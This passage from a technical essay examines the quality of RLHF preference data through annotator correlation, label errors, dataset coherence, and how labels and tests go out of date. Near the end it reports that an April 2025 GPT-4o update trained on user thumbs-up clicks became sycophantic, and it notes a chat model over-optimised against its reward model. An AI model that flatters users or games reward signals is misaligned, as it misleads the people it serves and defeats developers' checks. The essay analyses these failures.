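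The models' confidence scores don't solve the problem either, because a model's stated confidence matched agreement with its own other labels much better than agreement with people. Stated confidence also fell when the model saw six tweets at once. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, found similar instability when three Llama models sorted 816 biomedical papers by type of contribution. Reordering the options or reversing the question changed 5–25% of labels, with fewer changes in larger models. In rare categories, about half of the labels that matched the experts' were unstable, so a correct label may be partly due to luck.

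### Why 10,000 labels can be worth 911

An annotator's habits affect all of their labels, so 500 labels from one person contain less information than one label from each of 500 people. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which the variance of an estimate exceeds what it would be if every answer were independent. If each annotator gives m labels, and any two labels from the same annotator have a correlation of ρ, then:

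design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose 20 annotators give 500 labels each to estimate how often people choose the longer answer. Assuming a correlation (ρ) of only 0.02 between labels from the same annotator, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98. The 10,000 labels then give the same precision as about 911 independent ones, and the confidence interval is 3.3 times as wide as the formula for independent labels gives.

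More labels from the same 20 people would barely help, because the effective number could never exceed 20/0.02 = 1,000. If 200 people gave 50 labels each, the same 10,000 labels would be worth about 5,050 independent ones. Between 20 and 28 people, depending on the count, supplied about 80% of HH-RLHF, so with the same ρ their labels would be worth at most 1,000 to 1,400 independent ones for such an estimate. The true ρ could be well above or below 0.02, and anyone can estimate it from a dataset that identifies its annotators. The loss is serious when estimating an overall tendency, such as a taste for long answers, but much smaller when comparing two prompts that the same people judged, because their habits partly cancel out.

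Labels from a single model share the same tendencies, as labels from a single annotator would. Reiter and colleagues calculated a broader design effect that includes variation from the choice of model and task design. It was 76.7 for offensive language and 110.6 for hate speech. Their 3,000 tweets therefore estimated the share of hate speech about as precisely as 27 independent tweets would have without that variation.

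Comparisons can also be correlated because they come from the same task. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When OpenAI shuffled these pairs together as separate records, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping each prompt's pairs together fixed this.

### Estimated error rates

Some researchers estimate the share of wrong labels with a program. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions:

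| Dataset | Labels flagged |
|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | 38.97% |
| SHP, from online forums | 47.77% |

The model that flagged 39% of HH-RLHF may share the annotators' biases or misjudge an unusual but sincere preference, so 39% is not a reliable estimate of how many labels are wrong. Under the simple accuracy model, the error rate would be lower, since two equally accurate people who agree 63% of the time would each be wrong about 25% of the time.

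Scoring answers individually rather than in pairs may explain much of the 39%. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, nearly twice its 169,352 comparisons, and their method scores one answer at a time. They therefore probably treated each preferred answer as good and each rejected one as bad. But a rejected answer can be good, and many preferred answers in the harmlessness data were harmful. A model given only one of the two answers can't determine which was preferred, so its output will contradict many labels even if every comparison is correct. This explanation fits the pattern across datasets, since the three with low rates were scored on ratings of individual answers, while HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons.

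### What noisy labels do to trained models

Random errors shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores, but they don't reverse its rankings. In the earlier example of the panicking presenter, 73% of annotators preferred the sympathetic answer, which scored 1 point higher. If 20% of the labels flipped at random, the recorded share would fall to 64% and the score gap to 0.57. With enough labels, the reward model would still learn to score the sympathetic answer higher.

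With limited data, random errors do more damage because a model can memorise them. Pan and colleagues flipped some of the training labels in three datasets, then compared ordinary training with a method that ignores labels that conflict with those of similar texts. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward model explained 77% of the variation in the correct test labels with this method, up from 64% with ordinary training. The improvement in finished language models was smaller. A Qwen model gave safe responses to 74.5% of one set of attacks when its reward model was trained with the filtering method, compared with 72.7% when the reward model was trained the ordinary way.

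In that experiment the researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had flipped them. When annotators sincerely disagree, the same filter could remove minority preferences along with the mistakes.

A related problem is that ordinary training can produce a reward model that scores the two answers in a pair almost as far apart when annotators are split as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings and found that the average gap between the two scores was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 where they diverged, and 0.86 where most called it a tie. Training on every individual label didn't fix this. Their alternative, a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, was better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones. It can only learn that range from the individual labels, which are missing from a dataset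 that publishes only the majority choice.

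## Coherence: whether the data agree with themselves and with other data

A statistical office can check its labour force figures without knowing the true value of any of them, because the employed and the unemployed must add up to the labour force. Statisticians call such a relation an accounting identity. In national accounts, total spending on a country's output must equal the total income from producing it. Estimates of the two come from different sources and rarely match, so the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the gap between them as a "statistical discrepancy".

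Internal coherence means that data satisfy relations like these, while comparability concerns gaps between data from different sources, places or periods.

Data can have either property and still be inaccurate. In the invented unemployment survey, recording some workers as unemployed moved them from one column to another, so the total still added up. An annotator who always picks the longer answer gives perfectly consistent labels, even when the longer answers are bad. A failed check shows that something is wrong, but it usually doesn't show which figure is wrong.

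### Looking for an accounting identity

Preference data should pass a few simple consistency checks. Swapping the order of two answers on the screen shouldn't change which one wins. If a dataset supplies both scores and a winner, the winner should have the higher score. UltraFeedback sometimes fails the second check. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that it gives some preferred and rejected answers the same score, so the choice of winner can be arbitrary.

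A more ambitious check would test whether preferences are transitive. If people prefer answer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. If they prefer C to A instead, the preferences form a cycle, and no set of reward scores fits, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. When each answer wins its comparison by the same margin, a Bradley-Terry reward model gives all three the same score, even if 60% of people preferred the winner in each pair. Raising A's score would improve the fit to its win over B but worsen the fit to its loss to C by at least as much.

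The best-known datasets can't show how common preference cycles are, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) counts 115,396 pairs for 115,092 prompts in its version of HH-RLHF, so almost no prompt has the three comparisons that a cycle needs. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer have several pairs per prompt, but the pairs are derived from numerical ratings of single answers, which can't form a cycle. InstructGPT's annotators ranked the answers to each prompt, which also rules out a cycle within one person's ranking. Cycles are absent from these datasets because of how researchers collected the data, so their absence isn't evidence that people's preferences are coherent.

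Anyone who collects the missing comparisons will also find cycles that come from noise. If three answers are equally good and a different annotator judges each pair at random, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so 25% of such triples will form one. If the answers score 2, 1 and 0 and the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, about 13% will still form a cycle. Cycles are evidence against a single scale of quality only if they occur more often than noise alone would produce.

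Some cycles are legitimate because they come from a sensible rule applied consistently. Suppose an annotator prefers the shorter of two answers unless the longer one scores more than seven points higher for accuracy, out of 100. Answer A is the shortest and scores 80, B is longer and scores 85, and C is the longest and scores 90. The annotator picks A over B and B over C because those gaps are only five points, but picks C over A because that gap is ten.

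Cycles can also come from combining several people's rankings. If one person ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each person's ranking is transitive, so deleting one of their votes as an error would be a mistake.

A developer can avoid assuming transitivity by training a model that reads both answers together and predicts the winner, instead of scoring each answer separately. Dong and colleagues trained such a model and a Bradley-Terry model on the same data. The pairwise model did much better on a benchmark's reasoning questions (94.7% against 86.4%) and about the same on the rest. This doesn't show that cycles caused the gap, since comparing two solutions side by side may make errors easier to spot.

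### Contradictions between similar records

Transitivity applies to answers to one prompt. A looser check is whether annotators treated similar prompts alike. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, used this idea to search the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF for bad labels. The method takes its name from the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among the members of a team, and works as follows:

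1. For each record, a program finds the 15 records with the most similar prompts.
2. A language model reads the record's conversation and both replies, and the program notes the probability that the model gives to the reply the annotator chose.
3. The model reads the record again after seeing one neighbouring record and its label as an example. The program repeats this for each neighbour and averages the changes in log-probability.
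4. The program compares this average with the averages of the neighbours and flags the most extreme records in both directions.

Labels at the low end look ordinary until the model is shown how annotators labelled similar cases. The model rated labels at the high end as implausible from the start, so those flags partly reflect disagreement with the model rather than with the rest of the dataset.

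Song and colleagues took the top 8,500 records, or 5.3%, and paired each with the neighbour that most lowered the probability of its label. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged whether either label was wrong. It confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the pairs, which yielded 3,873 distinct flawed records. It judged the flagged record's label wrong in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% when the researchers started from random records. If the 14.9% figure is accurate, the whole training set contains about 24,000 bad labels, and the audit found only a fraction of them.

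The flawed records include preferred replies that stop mid-sentence, repeat themselves in a loop, give made-up web addresses or refuse a safe request. In one example from the test data, which the researchers audited separately, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether they can drive. The preferred reply suggests that they try driving to find out, while the rejected one suggests a bus or an Uber. In the paired record, a user asks for help cheating their way out of a drink-driving charge, and the annotator preferred a refusal.

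These two labels answer different questions, so they don't contradict each other in the way that two sums can. The first is bad because its advice is dangerous. The arbitrator's instructions defined a contradiction as a pair in which at least one label is objectively wrong, so the 41% is a model's estimate of the share of suspicious pairs with at least one wrong label. Similarity between records only helped to find those pairs.

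An example from HelpSteer2 is closer to a failed identity. Two users asked for literature on systems for reporting road problems, and both replies cited studies that appear to be invented. One annotator gave the reply 4 out of 4 for helpfulness and another gave 1. Annotators who followed the same standard shouldn't have differed so much, whatever the right score is.

### What a model arbitrator can establish

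A model arbitrator can apply a written rule to thousands of records, and is probably reliable on faults visible in the text, such as a reply that stops mid-sentence. It is also fairly consistent, since Gemini repeated its verdict on 90 of 99 HH-RLHF pairs.

But arbitrators often disagree. Song and colleagues also had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the 448 flagged test pairs. Gemini found a contradiction in 38% of them, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. Any two agreed on 60–68% of the pairs. Given how often each one found a contradiction, chance would produce about 56% agreement, so kappa averages only about 0.2. Flagged pairs are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones, but agreement this low is still weak support for calling a label objectively wrong based on one model's judgment.

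The arbitrator, Gemini, also has no access to what annotators were thinking. Its instructions gave harmlessness priority over helpfulness, while Anthropic's crowdworkers judged only one of the two at a time. A worker who correctly chose the more helpful of two replies could therefore have produced a label that Gemini counted as an error.

Song and colleagues trained a model on the whole dataset to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the arbitrator. Late in training, the model favoured the recorded choice in 71% of ordinary records but in only 41% of those the arbitrator had called flawed. This is good evidence that these records conflict with the rest of the data, but not that they are wrong, because a sincere minority view would produce the same pattern.

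After the researchers reversed or removed the flawed records, accuracy on the original test labels rose only slightly, from 68.45% to 68.96%. Another run on the repaired data, with an earlier version of the training software, reached 68.55%, so a single run is weak evidence of a gain this small.

### Pooling different kinds of judgment

Comparability becomes a problem when developers combine datasets. Dong and colleagues pooled ten public datasets, about 849,000 preference pairs in all, into a collection known as the RLHFlow mix and used it to train a single Bradley-Terry reward model. In doing so, they treated a crowdworker's choice, a Reddit vote and a GPT-4 rating as the same measure.

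| Dataset | Who or what judged | Pairs | Average tokens, preferred answer | Average tokens, rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 115,396 | 82 | 74 |
| SHP | Reddit voters | 93,301 | 174 | 89 |
| HelpSteer | Paid annotators | 37,131 | 116 | 89 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Human annotators | 26,874 | 70 | 75 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 | 280 | 211 |
| UltraInteract | GPT-4 | 161,927 | 397 | 417 |
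| CodeUltraFeedback | GPT-3.5 | 50,156 | 428 | 401 |
| OpenOrca | GPT-4 | 6,926 | 165 | 261 |

The winning answer is on average twice as long as the losing one in the Reddit data, but much shorter than the losing one in OpenOrca. Some of this difference must come from the different prompts and answers in each dataset. Even so, a reward model that learned to prefer longer answers from the Reddit data would often be wrong on OpenOrca.

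Nobody seems to have chosen how much each kind of judgment should count. UltraFeedback supplies 19% of the prompts but 40% of the pairs, because four answers to a prompt can form six pairs. HH-RLHF supplies 34% of the prompts and 14% of the pairs. Models labelled 68% of the pairs in the mix, which is meant to approximate human feedback.

The sources can also differ in scale. Suppose 73% of crowdworkers prefer one answer to another, while GPT-4 chooses the same answer 95% of the time because its labels are less noisy. A Bradley-Terry model would put the answers 1 point apart if fitted to the crowdworkers' labels and 2.9 points apart if fitted to GPT-4's. A reward model trained on the mix could therefore learn larger gaps for the kinds of prompt that GPT-4 labelled, even if the answers to those prompts differ no more in quality than the rest.

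Details also get lost when others reuse a mix. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, trained on eight of the ten sources and left out the finer ratings that some of them provide. They list the 115,396 pairs as the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Dong and colleagues' description doesn't mention this restriction, so someone who read only that description could easily believe that the mix included Anthropic's harmlessness data. The count is consistent with the helpfulness part alone, since the full training set has 160,800 pairs, of which about 42,000 concern harmlessness.

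When a statistical office replaces a survey, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a while to learn how their results relate. A developer could similarly have every source judge the same few hundred pairs, and record where each label came from.

### Checking five datasets against one reward model

Djuhera and colleagues compared five datasets record by record, including UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and the much larger TuluDPO. They scored both answers in every pair with a reward model from Dong and colleagues. In four of the datasets, the preferred answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. It scored higher more often in the fifth, which contrasts working code with deliberately broken code.

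The 20–30% of labels that the reward model disagrees with aren't necessarily errors. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a reward model that agrees with the labels 70–80% of the time matches them about as often as another person would. Some of the conflict in HelpSteer2 may come from how the researchers built its pairs. They averaged ratings that included verbosity and complexity, so a long-winded answer could win without being better. The check also isn't fully independent, because the RLHFlow mix contains UltraFeedback, one of the datasets under test.

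The researchers then built a new mixture called UltraMix. They kept pairs with well-written prompts whose labels matched the reward model's ranking, and dropped duplicates and low-scoring answers. The first version had 170,000 pairs. After it did poorly on coding and on following instructions, they added about 20,000 more. The final version is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five originals. These are average scores on 14 benchmarks for two models trained on each dataset:

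| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, final version | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final version also beat TuluDPO on six other models. But the first version, which relied most on filtering, gained only 0.2 and 0.9 points, and most of the improvement came from the pairs added later. The researchers chose those pairs after seeing the scores on the same benchmarks, so the final scores are probably somewhat too high. UltraMix is good evidence that developers can do as well with less data, but weaker evidence that coherence itself improves models.

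### Comparing languages and test set-ups

Suppose French annotators choose the shorter answer more often than American annotators do. The two groups may have different tastes, the French word for "helpful" may suggest something different, or the model may write worse long answers in French. To separate these explanations, a developer could have bilingual annotators judge the same pairs, with the language assigned at random. If their choices change with the language, at least part of the gap comes from the wording or the translation.

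Benchmark scores have a similar problem because they depend on how the test is set up. Song and colleagues found that one version of their model matched the human labels in the HH-RLHF test data about 62% of the time when they prompted it to pick the better reply, and 68–69% of the time when they compared how much training had changed the probability of each reply. Djuhera and colleagues report that the Llama model trained on TuluDPO scored 67% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 46% on HumanEval+, which uses the same problems but tests the code more thoroughly.

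The formula for an average can change a ranking. Ye and colleagues list results on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and describe the overall score as the plain average of four categories. Two entries have identical results in all four categories but overall scores of 83.6 and 84.7, and only 84.7 is the plain average. The lower score probably includes a fifth group of tests, which the benchmark originally counted at half weight.

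This affects the paper's main comparison. Its new method has the highest listed score, 87.8, ahead of 86.3 for a reward model trained on HelpSteer2. But the HelpSteer2 model's four category results average 88.8, so the HelpSteer2 model leads if the same formula applies to both. That model is far larger, so the new method may still be an improvement for its size.

### Disagreement that should stay in the data

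Critics can object that forcing labels to agree erases real differences between people. In the earlier example of the panicking presenter, a filter like UltraMix's would delete the records of the 27 in 100 annotators who preferred the blunt answer, because the reward model scores the sympathetic one higher. The remaining labels would all favor the sympathetic answer, so the Bradley-Terry fit would push the two scores apart without limit.

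To guard against this, Song and colleagues told the arbitrator not to count toss-ups and matters of taste as errors, and they never deleted the 1.5% of records with the most isolated prompts. The second rule protects records on unusual topics, but not those that express uncommon views on common topics. The accuracy test wouldn't reveal the loss of those views either, because its labels come from the same kind of annotators, most of whom side with the majority.

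The objection is strong against filters that remove dissent, but it doesn't apply to coherence as statistical offices use the term. They require the numbers of employed and unemployed people to add up to the labour force, but they don't require respondents to give the same answers. Similarly, preference data should be consistent for one annotator over time, and across all annotators on questions with a checkable answer or a written rule. On matters of taste, a developer should expect people to disagree and should keep their conflicting labels. Without annotator identities, which the public version of HH-RLHF lacks, nobody can tell whether two conflicting labels come from one careless person or from two people who disagree.

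## Timeliness: how labels and tests go out of date

Statistical offices measure timeliness (the lag between the period the data describe and their release) and punctuality (how long after the promised date the release comes). The European Commission's *ESS Quality and performance Indicators 2014* (2014) lists separate indicators for the lag of first results, the lag of final results, and punctuality. Statistics Denmark's *Timeliness and punctuality* describes statistics that come out 12 months after the end of the period they cover, usually on the announced date. INSEE, France's statistical office, publishes a release calendar for its main economic indicators four months ahead (*Principle 13*, 2023), so anyone can check whether a release is late.

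To calculate such a lag for a preference dataset, a user needs to know when the models wrote the answers and when the annotators compared them. The year of publication is a poor substitute. If a dataset appears in October 2026 but its annotators worked in early 2025 on answers from a 2024 model, the labels are more than a year old at release. If the publisher gives no dates, users cannot measure the dataset's timeliness or tell whether it was collected years ago or last month.

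For training data, age at the time of use often matters more than age at release. Researchers still train models on HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, and its labels keep aging no matter how promptly Anthropic published them. Punctuality matters mainly to developers who buy labels and schedule training around delivery. Lambert reports that vendors book work on mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and that some delivered what they had agreed to only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

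Labels go out of date when the models' answers, the instructions or the annotators change. Evaluation datasets also age, for partly different reasons.

### Labels on an old model's answers

Suppose a model's answers run from 50 to 200 words, and annotators usually prefer the longer of two answers because the short ones leave things out. The reward model learns that longer is better. Policy optimisation then pushes the language model towards 600-word answers, which people dislike. Every label is still correct, but none of them involves a 600-word answer, so the reward model extrapolates and scores these answers too highly.

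*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a distribution shift. Developers fit the reward model to answers from the starting model, then use it to score answers from a model that differs more from the starting model with each update. The paper proposes retraining the reward model on the old comparisons with importance weights, which count a comparison more heavily if the current model is more likely than the old one to write its answers. Retraining after every few updates was enough to improve results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But weighting can't help with 600-word answers if the old model never wrote any. It also requires the old model's probability for every answer, so developers can't use it on a dataset that doesn't identify which model wrote each answer.

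The more direct remedy is to collect new labels on the current model's answers. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, and Lambert says early reports on Claude also describe several rounds of RLHF. He notes that many new teams now avoid collecting human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 partly on HelpSteer3, a public dataset from 2025.

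A more recent Meta project gives some idea of how much fresh labels matter. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers trained a series of reward models, each on all the labels collected up to a certain date, and measured how often each one predicted the annotators' choices in four batches:

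| Labels used for training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Up to 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Up to 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| Up to 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did far worse on static chats from the next batch than on those from the batches it had trained on. On comparisons from interactive chats, the September reward model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3% on the next batch, which is no better than guessing.

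However, the table doesn't show labels steadily losing value with age. The September reward model did as well on the December batch as on the October one, when with gradual ageing it should have done worse. The batches may have differed in other ways, such as in their prompts or annotators, or the test pairs may have closely resembled training pairs from the same batch. Recency may have helped a little, since adding the November labels raised accuracy on the December batch from 55.5% to 61.9%. Training a reward model only on December labels and testing it on the September batch would help separate these explanations. If it did as badly there as the September model did on the December batch, the problem would be differences between batches, not age.

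Version 12 of the chat model is an example of what can go wrong when a model's answers become too different from those that were labelled. The reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But in a randomised test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that training had pushed the chat model towards answers that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now aim to keep this win rate below 65%.

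Prompts can also go out of date. When the researchers trained the same model on prompts from conversations with either its latest version or earlier ones, the newer prompts led to 10.6% more engagement among active users. Engagement isn't the same as quality, but the result suggests that it matters when prompts were collected.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) proposes keeping a reward model current by training it on pairs of answers that the language model wrote before and after each round of training. This provides recent training data without the cost of paying annotators. But if a round makes the answers worse in a way the reward model doesn't detect, no human label will correct the error.

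### When the instructions change

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised the guidance around five values because models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. An earlier version, described in OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, set a "warm, empathetic, and helpful" default style and gave guidance on formatting. The new version drops most of the detailed style guidance and has models adapt their style to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

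In the example of the panicking presenter, an annotator who applied the earlier style guidance would probably choose the sympathetic answer. Under the new version, the choice depends more on the user. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that new sections cover how the model should use context such as past chats and memories. If this user has often asked ChatGPT to skip the sympathy, the blunt answer is better. A label that was correct under the earlier guidance may therefore now be wrong. An annotator can't easily relabel the pair, because the old record doesn't include the user's past chats.

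This example assumes that annotators' instructions follow the Model Spec. Lambert writes that outsiders don't know exactly how the Spec translates into data collection, and the popular public example of annotator instructions is still the one OpenAI released for InstructGPT. Annotators may have received new guidance months before October, or none at all. The change may also be small. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

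Meta's researchers deliberately kept their annotation guidelines nearly constant. They say this is why adding new batches didn't reduce the reward model's accuracy on old ones. That is plausible, but they didn't compare their project with one whose guidelines changed. They did adjust the guidelines after version 12 started overusing emojis, so labels from before and after the adjustment may conflict on emoji use.

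The US government ran a new Current Population Survey questionnaire alongside the old one for 18 months before adopting it in January 1994. This let statisticians estimate how much of any jump in measured unemployment came from the new questions.

A developer can do the same on a small scale by having annotators relabel 400 old pairs, half assigned at random to the old instructions and half to the new. The group with the old instructions is needed because people often change their choices even when the instructions stay the same. Suppose 30% of labels change under the old instructions and 40% under the new. The new instructions account for about 10 percentage points of the change, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 19. If nearly all the extra changes are in pairs that differ in style, the developer can relabel those pairs and keep the old labels for the rest.

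### When the annotators change

Drift is a change over time in how annotators label that isn't caused by a change in the items. Annotators learn what the instructions mean, and they get tired. Some leave and are replaced by people who read the instructions differently. Some start using AI tools. If several annotators paste their comparisons into the same chatbot, they will probably agree with each other more often. A developer who tracked only agreement would mistake this for an improvement.

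Labels can change within a single annotation job. In an experiment by Kern and colleagues, the share of tweets labelled offensive was 4.6 percentage points lower when annotators had already labelled the whole set for hate speech. The gap may be due to tiredness or to having already judged the same tweets.

There is less evidence on preference comparisons over weeks or months. Lambert's list of the field's open questions includes how repetitive labelling shifts people's preferences. Drift could explain some of the differences between Meta's batches, but the prompts and models may also have changed.

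Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that sustained stress, for instance from reading distressing material, could cause annotators' preferences to drift toward answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and put off practical advice. They present a plan for testing this but have no findings yet.

Their argument about how the effect would reach a model starts with simple arithmetic. If annotators give 20% of labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, its overall share rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. More labels wouldn't remove this shift, because it is a bias. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the validating answer's score rises by 0.12 relative to the other answer's. Policy optimisation can then amplify the difference:

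change in odds = e^(0.12/λ)

λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds of the validating answer rise by a factor of 3.3. A model that was equally likely to write either answer would now write the validating one 77% of the time. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real values.

Most documented evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers, though some vendors may move workers between the two kinds of task.

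Their audit would give models 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five answers to each. Programs would then measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and its ratio of validation to advice. If the hypothesis is right, validation will be concentrated in answers to distressed users, whereas a general push towards a warm tone would affect all topics about equally.

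That comparison seems too weak to identify strain. A developer who wanted its model to be gentle with grieving users and brisk about tax returns would produce much the same pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list intentional design as an alternative explanation, and say that attributing the pattern to annotators' strain would require data on the annotators or a controlled experiment. Their planned pilot, on three training stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B, tests only whether the measurements work. It also wouldn't reveal much about human annotators, because GPT-4o supplied ratings for that model's newly generated comparisons.

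A developer could test the hypothesis more directly by using its own records to check whether an annotator's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content. This requires annotator identities, timestamps and a history of what each person has read. If labels stayed stable after adjusting for topic, model version and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

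### Checking for drift with anchor items

An anchor item is a comparison that a developer repeatedly inserts into annotators' work without telling them. The developer gives each anchor a reference label in advance and tracks how often annotators agree with it. Because the item stays the same, a change in the labels must come from the annotators, their instructions or the form.

Suppose agreement falls from 78% in the first round to 66% in a later one. With n independent items in each round, the usual test divides the drop by its standard error:

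z = (0.78 − 0.66) / √(0.72 × 0.28 × 2/n)

Here 0.72 is the average of the two rates. With 100 items per round, z is 1.9, just below the usual threshold of 1.96, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. With 400 items, z is 3.8, and chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap. If a few annotators label all the anchors, their habits make the labels less independent, so the developer needs more items or more people. Frequent checks also make a false alarm more likely. If nothing has changed, 12 independent checks at the 1.96 threshold have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

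A real drop in agreement still needs an explanation. Suppose half the labels in the later round come from people who also worked in the first. If they still agree with the reference labels 77% of the time and newcomers agree 55% of the time, the average is 66%, and the developer should train the newcomers better. If both groups agree 66% of the time, changed instructions are a more likely cause. The reference labels may then be out of date, and annotators may disagree with them because they are following the new instructions correctly.

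Reference labels should come from several people. Meta's researchers trained a reward model on pairs with unanimous labels from three annotators. Its accuracy rose by 4 points on test pairs that were also unanimous, but by only 0.01 points on test pairs with one randomly chosen label each. But unanimous pairs are easier to judge, so using only these as anchors might miss drift on close comparisons.

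Annotators may also start to recognise anchors that never change. The Current Population Survey has a similar problem with households. People interviewed for the first time tend to report more unemployment than those who have answered before, so the survey itself seems to affect the answers. The survey deals with this by rotating households. Each one answers for four months, takes eight months off, then answers for four more. About three quarters of the sample carries over from one month to the next, which makes monthly changes easier to measure. A developer could likewise replace a quarter of the anchors each round and compare rounds on the ones they share.

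### How tests go out of date

A test can become wrong when the world changes. Until 28 October 2026, the correct answer to "What does OpenAI's current Model Spec call the model?" was "the assistant". The new version uses "GPT". A test with the old answer in its key would now score a model that doesn't know about the change above one that does. The question needs either a date, such as "as of September 2026", or a new key.

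Test questions can also leak into training data, which is known as contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but 20% of the questions, with answers, were in its training data. If it gets all of those right and 60% of the others, it scores 68%. One way to check for a leak is to test the model on new questions written after its training data ends. A score of 60% on the new questions would suggest a leak, provided they are no harder than the old ones. This check requires dates for both the questions and the training data.

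Meta's researchers keep the conversations they use for offline evaluation separate from those they use for training, and periodically update the evaluation prompts. If all the prompts change at once, scores from different dates are no longer comparable. Replacing only some of them each time leaves enough shared prompts to compare old and new models.

A test also stops being useful when most models get nearly everything right. *CharacterFlywheel*, published in 2026, includes scores for three leading 2024 models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Llama 3 405B got 96.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.4% and GPT-4o 96.1%. With that many questions, the 95% interval for each score is about one point either way, so the scores don't establish a ranking. Scores on newer tests are also nearing the maximum. Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 92.1% on a coding benchmark in 2026, which leaves less than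 eight points for later models to gain, and fewer if some of the answer keys are wrong.

### Fast feedback and the GPT-4o update

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are about the most timely feedback a developer can get, because users give them while reading the current model's answers. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that used these clicks as an additional reward signal. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* lists "fresher data" among the update's other changes. Users soon complained that the model flattered them, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

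OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a later statement that the changes had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. OpenAI believed that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together, so the episode doesn't show how much the clicks contributed.

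According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because tests with users had gone well. Those user tests relied on clicks, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. If users click thumbs-up when a model flatters them, training on clicks will produce flattery, and a test based partly on clicks will favour it.

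Meta's researchers found several reasons why clicks are misleading. Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common. They often don't click when the model asks a clarifying question, but do when it gives the final answer, so a model that predicts clicks scores long answers higher than useful questions. The researchers therefore don't train directly on predicted clicks, and use them only as one of several scores when choosing which of a model's answers to train on.

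Statistical offices often face the same trade-off, and many publish a quick first estimate followed by a slower final one. A developer could treat clicks as provisional until slower evidence arrives, such as whether users are still satisfied a month later. OpenAI said after the episode that it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But Meta produced about one version of its chat model a month, so such evidence would often be about a model that Meta had already replaced.

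## Errors found after release, and how revisions are recorded

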